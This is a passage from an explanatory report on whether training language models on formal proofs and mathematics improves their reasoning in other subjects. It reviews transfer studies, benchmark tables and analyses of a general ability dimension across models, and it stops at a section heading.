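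### Does formal training help with anything else?

If a model needs informal reasoning to write formal proofs, practice at writing them might strengthen that reasoning, especially since Lean accepts only valid arguments. To find out, researchers would have to test the model's reasoning outside Lean before and after its formal training. The published scores for Hilbert, LEAP and Seed-Prover 1.5 are all on formal problems, so they don't show whether other reasoning improved.

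*Let's Reason Formally* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal prover to answer ordinary mathematics questions. If a question asks for the smallest number *C* with some property, a language model restates it as a theorem that such a number exists, then translates the theorem into Lean. The prover, which has 7 billion weights, receives both the original question and the theorem. It usually works out the answer in words before writing Lean, and a general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, extracts that answer from the prover's reasoning.

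| Method | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Full method without the specialised prover | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| Full method | 89.8% | 84.3% |

MATH-500 has 500 problems from many areas of school mathematics, and the AMC set has 83 from an American school contest. Without the specialised prover, about two-thirds of the improvement on MATH-500 remained. Most of the improvement on AMC disappeared, but that was a difference of only three problems.

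The scoring may also have favoured the full method. Each method had 16 attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer. The full method mixed attempts from the prover with some from Qwen, and two models that make different mistakes will tend to succeed more often than one model trying repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen still failed on the problems that only the full method had solved, even with 64 attempts. But it typically kept reconsidering its work and gave no answer, so the cap of 8,192 tokens on each response may have contributed to these failures. They did not test the prover before its formal training, so the experiment shows that adding a prover can help, but doesn't show that learning Lean made the prover better at informal mathematics.

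Training on synthetic logic provides more direct evidence of transfer. A computer can generate exercises such as "Every wug is heavy, nothing heavy floats, and Dax is a wug. Does Dax float?" Because the words are invented, a model can't answer from prior knowledge and has to follow the logic. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024) reports that extra training on a large and varied collection of these exercises substantially improved the abilities of leading models of the time. This supports the idea that practice in strict deduction can transfer, but Lean proofs may not have the same effect. Logic exercises teach a few rules that apply everywhere, while much of the work in Lean is finding the right theorem in its library and getting the code to compile.

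Aleph Prover is a possible case of transfer within Lean. Logical Intelligence fine-tuned it to prove that computer programs behave correctly, and then found that it was also very good at competition mathematics. The company gives no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it may already have been good at mathematics.

Specialised provers also seem to be worse than general-purpose models at using ordinary language. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on 298 university-level theorems in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9% and GPT-5.4 only 10.6%, but hints in words helped general-purpose models and sometimes made the provers worse. Kung and colleagues saw something similar with Lean's error messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the easier olympiad-style problems with 128 separate attempts, and 36.6% when it could instead use the messages to revise a single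 attempt up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 10.0% to 6.6%, or from three problems to two. Wang and colleagues needed a second model to extract their prover's answers because formal training had left it unable to present them in the required form.

These results don't establish that formal training damages other abilities. Goedel-Prover-V2 has only 32 billion weights, and a model that small might have been poor at using hints and error messages before it was trained on Lean. Presenting an answer in the wrong format is also not a failure of reasoning. As with the positive results, there is no comparison between the prover and the same model before formal training.

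Yuan and colleagues also found that most models, including general-purpose ones, solved 30 of their problems much less often after experts rewrote them to look different while requiring the same mathematics. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain formula describes a triangle, and the new version asks for the smallest convex set containing the triangle's corners. If success in Lean doesn't reliably carry over to a rewording of the same problem, it is unlikely to carry over easily to law or planning.

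Learning formal proof might instead improve how a model argues without changing how often it is right. There is some evidence of this in people. *The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (2026) compares students who actively used a proof-checking program with students who did not. The users wrote more explicit proofs on paper, for instance by announcing each case before dealing with it, but their grades were not significantly higher. A benchmark that checks only final answers would miss a similar improvement in a language model.

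### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with several copies of one general-purpose model and give each a different kind of extra training, with the same amount of computing. Where possible the copies should practise on the same mathematical problems. The scores below are invented, to show how the comparison would work:

| Extra training | Score on logic puzzles |
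|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Lean proofs, with reasoning in words allowed | 58% |
| Lean proofs only, with no words | 51% |
| The same problems in words, with checked answers | 57% |
| Programming tasks with automatic tests | 55% |

The improvement in logical reasoning would come mostly from practice at reasoning in words, with Lean strictly checking the work. Ordinary mathematical practice gives nearly the same benefit as formal proof, programming gives more than half of it, and Lean without words gives almost none. A study with only the top two rows would find an eight-point gain and attribute it to formal proof. If the copy that wrote only Lean had reached 58%, formal proof itself would be the more likely cause.

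The tests should cover informal proofs, programming, and questions from subjects such as law and medicine, as well as puzzles. Graders would have to accept a correct answer in any format, because otherwise a habit of writing Lean would look like a loss of reasoning ability. They should also mark informal proofs for missing steps, in case models benefit as the students did. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with models of different sizes, because DeepSeek's small and large provers responded to written reasoning in opposite ways.

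## Does training on mathematics improve reasoning in other subjects?

Training a language model on mathematics often improves its programming and its answers to science questions. It helps much less with logic puzzles or questions about law and finance, and one common training method can badly damage everyday abilities such as following instructions. The evidence here is better than the evidence on formal proof, because several groups have tested a model before and after training it on mathematics alone. Three studies from 2025 still reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they used different tests, starting models and training methods.

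### One model, two ways of learning

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be a chatbot. They used about 47,000 mathematics problems to train it in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it made 16 attempts of its own at each problem.

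They then gave both versions 12 tests. Four are mathematical, four require other kinds of reasoning, and four are everyday language tasks that need little reasoning.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| MATH-500 (school mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
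| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
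| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two methods produced similar gains on most of the mathematics tests but differed sharply on the other tests. Reinforcement learning raised all 12 scores, while imitation lowered seven, including those on all four everyday tests.

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a transferability index:

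index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on the mathematics tests)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score. For the reinforcement-learning version, the relative gain on AIME 2024 is (55.7 − 13.0) / 13.0 = 3.28. The gains on the other mathematics tests are 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, so the average across all four is 1.759. The gains on the everyday tests are 1.82, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.14, with an average of 0.516. The index is 100 times the everyday average divided by the mathematics average, or 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = +29.3. The same calculation for the imitation version gives −41.2.

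The index exaggerates improvements on tests where the model started with a very low score. The score on CoQA rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which accounts for almost nine-tenths of the positive result for reinforcement learning. Without CoQA, the index would be about +5. The index is also divided by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there makes it larger. A third version of the model, trained to imitate answers that Qwen3-32B wrote without long reasoning, gained less than five points on average in mathematics and got worse at programming and healthcare questions. Its index for other reasoning was still +741.5, nearly all of it from the planning test.

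The planning scores are also suspicious. The test is multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored only 10.7%, probably because it often failed to give its answer in a form that the scoring program recognised. After training, all three versions scored at least 65%, which suggests that they learned how to format their answers as well as, or instead of, how to plan. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) documents this effect in another model, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to as much as 65% after training, partly because it learned the expected answer format.

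Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and list indices for 15 of them. On everyday tasks, the index was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. On other reasoning tasks, it was positive for 14 of the 15. Their summary that most strong mathematical models fail to transfer their gains therefore depends heavily on the everyday tasks. The 15 models also differ in training data and starting points, so the experiment on Qwen3-14B is better evidence about the training methods.

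### What changed inside the model

To find out why imitation did so much damage, Huan and colleagues measured how far each version had moved from the original. One measure uses hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. They reduced these lists to two main directions of variation and calculated how far the average position had moved from the original's.

How far the hidden states moved doesn't explain the damage well. On mathematical text, they moved 8.5 units in the reinforcement-learning version and 19.2 in the imitation version. On everyday text, where imitation did the most damage, the distances were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. In the version that imitated short answers, the hidden states moved 113.7 units on everyday text, but its everyday scores fell less than those of the version that imitated long reasoning.

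Changes in the model's choice of words are more informative. The usual measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities of each possible next word before and after training:

divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is a word's probability after training and *q* its probability before. Suppose a model begins emails with "Dear" 90% of the time and "Hmm" 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.01 if training changes these figures to 85% and 15%, and 0.51 if it changes them to 50% each. On IFEval, the divergence was 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning version and 0.283 for the version that imitated short answers.

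One test prompt asks for a resignation email to a boss. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking of only 14 of the words and word pieces in the model's response. Training the model to imitate long reasoning taught it to treat a simple email as a difficult problem and changed the ranking of 158, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own text, whether through rewards or supervised learning. This is plausible because a model's own attempts consist of words it was already likely to produce, so reinforcing the good ones requires only modest changes to its weights. Another model's solutions can contain many words that the learner was unlikely to produce. Making those words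 more probable takes larger changes, which can affect unrelated tasks.

### Transfer to programming but not to finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied only reinforcement learning and found much less transfer. It compared 18 open models with the versions they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models were trained on and fell by 3.2 points in others.

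Those averages include models that practised programming, finance or conversation. Only five had trained on mathematics alone:

| Model | Change in mathematics | Change in everything else |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | +4.3 | −1.3 |
| OREAL-32B | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| OREAL-7B | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Open-RS3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

OREAL-7B improved more than any other model outside mathematics. Its score on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, rose from 20% to 81%. Its mathematics got slightly worse, so a gain in mathematical ability cannot have caused this improvement. The training may instead have helped the model to give usable answers. Without OREAL-7B, the average change outside mathematics is zero.

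Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger one. They trained three copies on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-intensive questions. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere.

The copy trained on mathematics improved at programming, for example from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench. Its losses were in knowledge-intensive subjects, where its results were mixed. It lost 7.3 points on the finance benchmark and 2.8 on one medical benchmark, stayed level in law, and gained slightly on another medical benchmark and on checking claims against tables.

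Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on whether two subjects require similar steps. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve a sample of tasks from every benchmark, and GPT-4o labelled each step as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared how often each type of step appeared. Lower numbers mean a more similar mix:

| Subjects compared | Difference in the mix of steps |
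|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 0.18 |
| Mathematics and knowledge-intensive questions | 0.29 |
| Programming and knowledge-intensive questions | 0.69 |

The ordering fits their explanation, but three comparisons are very little evidence for a general rule. Labels such as "planning" are also broad, and a plan for a proof may have little in common with a plan for reading a contract.

More training widened the gap between mathematics and other subjects. After 100 steps of a longer run, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 in other subjects. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

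### Short and long solutions

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, July 2025) covers more training methods than the other two studies. It evaluates the older methods on five mathematical benchmarks and eight general ones, including tests of logic, science and common sense.

One method is continued pretraining, in which a model is trained further to predict text, mainly mathematical text. DeepSeekMath, which was trained this way, beat a comparable model without this training on six of the eight general benchmarks. It scored 54.3% on science and technology questions, compared with 47.5% for the other model. Rho-Math, also trained this way, improved on only four of the eight.

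Training models to imitate short solutions worked worse. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Mistral-7B on ordinary conversation mixed with brief worked solutions, which were in words for one copy and used computer code for the other. Scores on school word problems rose from 40.7% to 72.4% for the first copy and 67.9% for the second, but both copies got worse on six of the eight general benchmarks, mostly by less than three points.

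Long solutions had almost the opposite effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that its developers fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems, with solutions that try different approaches and check their own work. Another version, s1.1, learned from 1,000 problems, mostly mathematical. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 solutions and trained a third version on the same questions. For these models they used a partly different and harder set of general tests:

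| Test | Original model | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1 with short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 65.4% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.4% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 21.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.0% | 55.1% | 60.6% | 53.5% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3% | 77.5% | 65.9% | 52.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% |
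| Average length of LogiQA answers, in tokens | 414 | 2,303 | 3,854 | 208 |

The two versions of s1.1 were trained on the same problems, but the one trained on long solutions got better at logic, while the one trained on short solutions got worse. The mathematical content can't explain the difference. LIMO and s1.1 had learned to work at length and check their work, and they did the same on questions about other subjects.

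Longer answers do not explain the gains from reinforcement learning. After this training, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 54.8% to 63.9% on LogiQA with answers of about the same length, and from 79.8% to 91.4% on HumanEval with answers less than half as long. Its science score stayed at 53.0%. The gains also varied by model. A version of Qwen specialised in mathematics improved from 44.4% to 65.2% in science after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its HumanEval score fell from 64.0% to 50.6%.

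### Why the studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues and Huan and colleagues both examined the models LIMO and s1.1, and their results show how much the choice of tests matters. Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning and concluded that long solutions transfer well. Huan and colleagues found the same on their reasoning tests, where the index was +16.8 for LIMO and about +13 for s1.1, but on everyday tasks the indices were −6.7 and −36.8. Both studies are right, because the models became better at difficult questions but worse at simple requests.

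The same applies to *Breaking Barriers*, the only one of the three studies to test law and finance. Hu and Huan agree that reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with programming.

#### The starting model

Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, so it could gain a great deal from learning to reason step by step and state a clear answer. Hu and colleagues trained a small model that could already do both. More training on mathematics could improve its mathematics without giving it new habits useful in other subjects.

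Hu and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This time the scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling. The model's score on one medical test rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. It can't have learned medicine from mathematics problems, so the training must have helped it use or express knowledge it already had.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) test the effect of the starting model most directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used Huan and colleagues' problems to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but many scores in other subjects rose for one model and fell for the other. Training them to imitate written solutions lowered all of Gemma's scores outside mathematics but raised Qwen's on some tests of knowledge and planning. The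 solutions were probably easier for Qwen to learn from because a larger Qwen model wrote them.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple model of strategies. A language model first picks a strategy for a question and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes strategies that worked on mathematics more common, and the preference carries over to similar-looking questions in other subjects. In the extreme case, the other strategies disappear. If the right strategy always leads to the right answer, the chance of success becomes:

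new chance = (original share of strategies that are favoured and also work here) / (original share of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a model writes equations in 20% of its attempts, works through every case in 30%, and relies on a familiar association in the other 50%. Suppose mathematics training then eliminates the use of the association and leaves the ratio of the other two methods unchanged. On a logic puzzle that only casework can solve, the chance of success doubles from 30% to 30 / (20 + 30) = 60%. On a question about everyday life that only the association can answer, it falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore improve performance on one task and reduce it on another, by amounts that depend on how often the model used each method before training.

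Real models changed less. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards, when the same number of answers was compared. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model might have used some of those strategies given more attempts.

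#### The training method

On-policy training explains only part of the disagreement. LIMO was trained to imitate other models' solutions, yet it improved on every general reasoning test that Zhou and colleagues gave it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that gains from imitation can transfer to other subjects if the solutions are good and training lasts long enough. Scores in those subjects fall at first, then recover and improve. Huan and colleagues stopped training after one and a half passes through their data, so they may have tested their imitation-trained model before its scores recovered.

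On-policy training does not always lead to transfer. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model gives feedback on every word. Students that practised only on mathematics problems came close to their teachers' level in programming, but mainly when teacher and student came from the same original model. With a teacher from a different original model, students improved mostly in the subject they practised, even though the training was equally on-policy.

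Feedback on mathematics problems also moved the students toward their teachers' behaviour in general. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, and one teacher that was worse at science than its student lowered the student's science score. When this kind of training improves abilities in other subjects, the improvement may come from the teacher rather than the mathematics.

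#### Gaining ability or keeping it

The word "transfer" is also used both for improving at another skill and for retaining it. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, a real improvement. The instruction-following score went from 69.2% to 70.0%, which shows only that the model retained this skill. That is far above the imitation version's 42.3%, but it is not evidence that training on mathematics improves instruction-following.

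Other work suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics is better at preserving skills in other subjects than at improving them. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning preserves a more even mix of skills than imitation does, with limited gains outside mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports steady improvement within mathematics, only marginal gains in programming and science, and worse results on logic puzzles in larger models.

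A higher score may not mean that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Cheng and colleagues let models make up to 1,024 attempts at each question. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when both had 1,024. Training made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve, but it stopped solving others. One exception was a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

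The experiments suggest that training on mathematics can improve reasoning in other subjects by giving models practice in habits such as working in steps and checking results. Models that lack these habits can gain a lot. There is little evidence that the training provides anything else those subjects need.

### Other subjects improve mathematics more than mathematics improves them

If mathematics mainly teaches general habits, practice in another subject might teach them just as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies on 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The logic problems were all of one type, in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The table gives the change in percentage points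 on each test:

| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems about truth-tellers and liars improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics did little for logic, and training on any other subject barely helped with puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics, so practice at almost any kind of reasoning could bring out what the model had already learned. Logic and puzzles were probably rare in that text, so the model had to be trained on them directly.

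The logic test in the table uses the same type of problem as the logic training, so the gain of 76.6 points may partly reflect practice with that format. The science gains are also doubtful, because after mathematics training the model scored 19.6% on a test where guessing among four options would give 25%. It scored 10.7% before the training, so it may only have learned to give an answer more often.

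A stronger demonstration uses harder mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, began with a version of the open model OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights and trained it further only on puzzles in which every part of the answer has to satisfy a set of rules. They then tested it on hard olympiad mathematics, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct:

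| Stage of training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | about 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | about 29% |
| With an added reward for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The researchers also labelled the types of step in the model's reasoning. Imitating solutions taught the model useful steps, and reinforcement learning combined them into longer chains of calculation and checking. But reinforcement learning also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or go back after a mistake. The added reward restored these steps, which coincided with the final gain of seven points. The puzzles contained no mathematics problems, so training on them must have improved how the model used mathematics it had already learned.

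Transfer also seems to depend more on the type of reasoning than on the topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors within mathematics in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They generated 2,000 problems about either probability or combinatorics. The natural solution to each problem either used an invariant (a quantity that stays the same while other things change) or counted the same collection in two ways.

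Goudarzi and colleagues compared training a model on problems that share the target problems' method with training it on problems that share their topic. For example, when the target was probability problems solved using an invariant, one copy of the model was trained on combinatorics problems solved using an invariant, and another on probability problems solved by counting in two ways. They made each combination of topic and method the target in turn, so that an unusually good set of training problems could not favour either kind of training overall.

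Across five models, practising the right method led to scores an average of 10.8 percentage points higher than practising the right topic. In a second experiment, which used number theory, geometry and two new methods, the difference was 14.3 points. When a model's two versions were compared on the same target, the one trained on the right method scored higher all 40 times. The problems on the same topic were more similar to the test problems by measures of wording and meaning, so similarity of this kind does not explain the advantage. In the first experiment, practising the right topic with the wrong method lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by an average of 6.3 points, while practising the right method raised them by 9.9.

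This finding may explain why mathematics helps with programming more than with finance, as Hu and colleagues proposed. The evidence is indirect, because every problem in the experiment was mathematical. The models also learned by imitating worked solutions, and reinforcement learning might produce different results.

The asymmetry makes improvement in mathematics a poor guide to improvement elsewhere. At the end of Yang and colleagues' experiment, the four copies scored between 58% and 66% in mathematics but between 26% and 98% in logic, and nobody could have told from the mathematics scores alone which copy had mastered logic. Mathematics is not an isolated skill in these models, however, because practice at puzzles affected it. Mathematical ability seems to draw on general habits of reasoning and on knowledge from pretraining that the models may lack in other subjects.

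### From small models to frontier systems

All of this evidence comes from models that are small compared with frontier systems. The largest model that Huan, Hu or Zhou tested has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek's large prover. Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They also used relatively little training, often a few hundred steps on between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of problems.

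The effect of model size is unclear. In Huan and colleagues' comparison, larger models lost less everyday ability after imitation. The index was −166 for the version of s1.1 with 7 billion weights and −37 for the version with 32 billion. Hu and colleagues found that larger models did not clearly transfer better, and the logic scores in *Scaling Behaviors* were worse for larger models. These trends cannot be used to predict the results for a model many times larger.

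Developers also have no reason to train a general-purpose model on mathematics alone. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a method that starts with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then adds programming, science, logic and other subjects. Both stages were necessary for the full gains. The order can matter too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% on mathematics and 41% on science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% and 25%.

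Training on several subjects together avoided most of these losses. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, while models trained on only one of these subjects scored 83%, 38% and 88% in their own subjects. A frontier model that is good at all three may therefore have been trained on all three, so we cannot tell from its scores alone how much the mathematics training helped with the other two.

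## Are models that are better at mathematics better at everything?

On the tests that researchers commonly use, a model that beats others at mathematics usually beats them at science, programming and general knowledge too. In most analyses, a single statistical dimension accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the differences between models. The training experiments in the last section isolated the effect of mathematics, but only in small models. Studies of benchmark scores cover models of every size, but the researchers have no control over how the models were trained, so these studies show clearly that abilities rise together but are much less able to show why.

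### How to find one dimension in a table of scores

Suppose five invented models take three tests, each with an average score of 50:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 50 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. To find the correlation between mathematics and programming, we subtract 50 from every score and multiply each model's two results. Model A gives −30 × −30 = 900. B and C give 0, and D and E give 300 each, for a total of 1,500. If the two columns were identical, the total would be 2,000, so the correlation is 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75. The same method gives 0.75 for programming and office work, but only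 0.25 for mathematics and office work.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. Here the best weighted sum, called the first component, is:

first component = 0.53 × mathematics + 0.66 × programming + 0.53 × office work

This formula uses each score's difference from 50. It gives 41.1 for D, 22.5 for E, 0 for B, −22.5 for C and −41.1 for A. The squares of these five numbers add up to about 4,390, while the squares of all 15 differences in the table add up to 6,000. The first component therefore accounts for 4,390 / 6,000, or 73%, of the variation.

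The second component, 0.71 × mathematics − 0.71 × office work, is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation. It accounts for 25% of the variation. C and E both score 21 on it, and the other three models score −14. Since C is weak overall and E is strong, this component describes a model's relative strength in mathematics and office work, regardless of its general level.

Even when the first component is large, a model can be unusually strong in one subject. The first component alone predicts a mathematics score of about 62 for E, but E scores 80.

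Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which separates what a test shares with other tests from what is specific to it. Percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable. With either method, researchers must decide how many dimensions are real. They often do this by generating random tables of the same size and keeping a dimension only if it is larger than nearly all of its random counterparts.

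### How strong the general dimension is

Epoch AI measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank AI models. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, programming, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a benchmark's subject made little difference to how it ranked the models. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes individual correlations unreliable.

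Across Ilić and Gignac's 591 models, the average correlation between tests was 0.73. The test most closely tied to the general factor was a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics, with a loading of 0.96. A loading is the *a* in the earlier equation for a test score, and its maximum here is 1. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but that structure did not fit the data. Besides the general factor, they found one for reading and knowledge but none for mathematics.

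Some of the mathematics tests correlated less with each other than with tests of other subjects. Scores on two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at 0.35, while scores on the statistics and algebra set correlated at 0.86 with scores on questions about health. The elementary sets had only 51 and 41 questions, so chance probably lowered their correlation. Most of the models were also small by current standards, with a median of 7 billion weights, and all dated from early 2024 or earlier.

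An earlier study found several dimensions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors:

| Factor | Share of variation | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | Answering questions about a passage, summarising news |
| Language modelling | 31% | Predicting the next word |
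| Reasoning | 17% | Mathematics, finding patterns in symbols |

Both mathematics tests depended strongly on the reasoning factor and hardly at all on the other two. The factors overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between reasoning and comprehension. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so one change to a model may help some abilities and harm others. But 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

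Recent studies mostly find one large dimension, sometimes with smaller ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one dimension explains almost 70% of the variation, and that up to three are larger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, with no sign of a second dimension. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for 96 versions of frontier models on 12 benchmarks. The last two studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent.

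The dimension is strong enough to predict unmeasured scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. A model's scores on five of these benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five covered science, programming, visual puzzles and two broad mixtures of academic questions. The predicted scores included mathematics, although none of the five was purely a mathematics test.

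### Where mathematics fits less well

The hardest mathematics seems less closely tied to the general dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight. The weight is 0.28 for a mock version of the AIME school competition, 0.25 for the first three tiers of FrontierMath's very difficult problems, and 0.19 for its hardest tier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, had one of the five lowest weights among their 133 benchmarks. The reason may be that most models score close to zero on such problems, which leaves too little variation for a strong correlation with other benchmarks.

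Epoch AI's second component is weaker than the first, and only just larger than random data would give. It separates agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools, from visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end. GPT-5 was at the opposite end, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Those two were never strong at advanced mathematics, so the component may have more to do with vision than with mathematics.

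Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second dimension, but in their analysis competition mathematics falls on the same side as agentic web searches, with programming and long documents on the other. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its general level therefore tends to be better at agentic web searches, whereas in the other analysis it tends to be worse at agentic work. Both results depend on estimates of missing scores, and the two studies used different benchmarks.

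Mathematics may not be a single ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the general component from the scores of 19 models on five tests. In what remained, harder mathematics problems correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school word problems correlated with programming (0.53). Most other pairs of tests correlated negatively, which Krakauer interprets as models gaining one ability at the expense of another.

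The negative correlations are weak evidence of trade-offs, because the method produces them automatically. The analysis removes each model's general level, and the results that remain must roughly cancel out, so a model that scores above its own level on one test must score below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

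### Other sources of correlation

#### Progress over time

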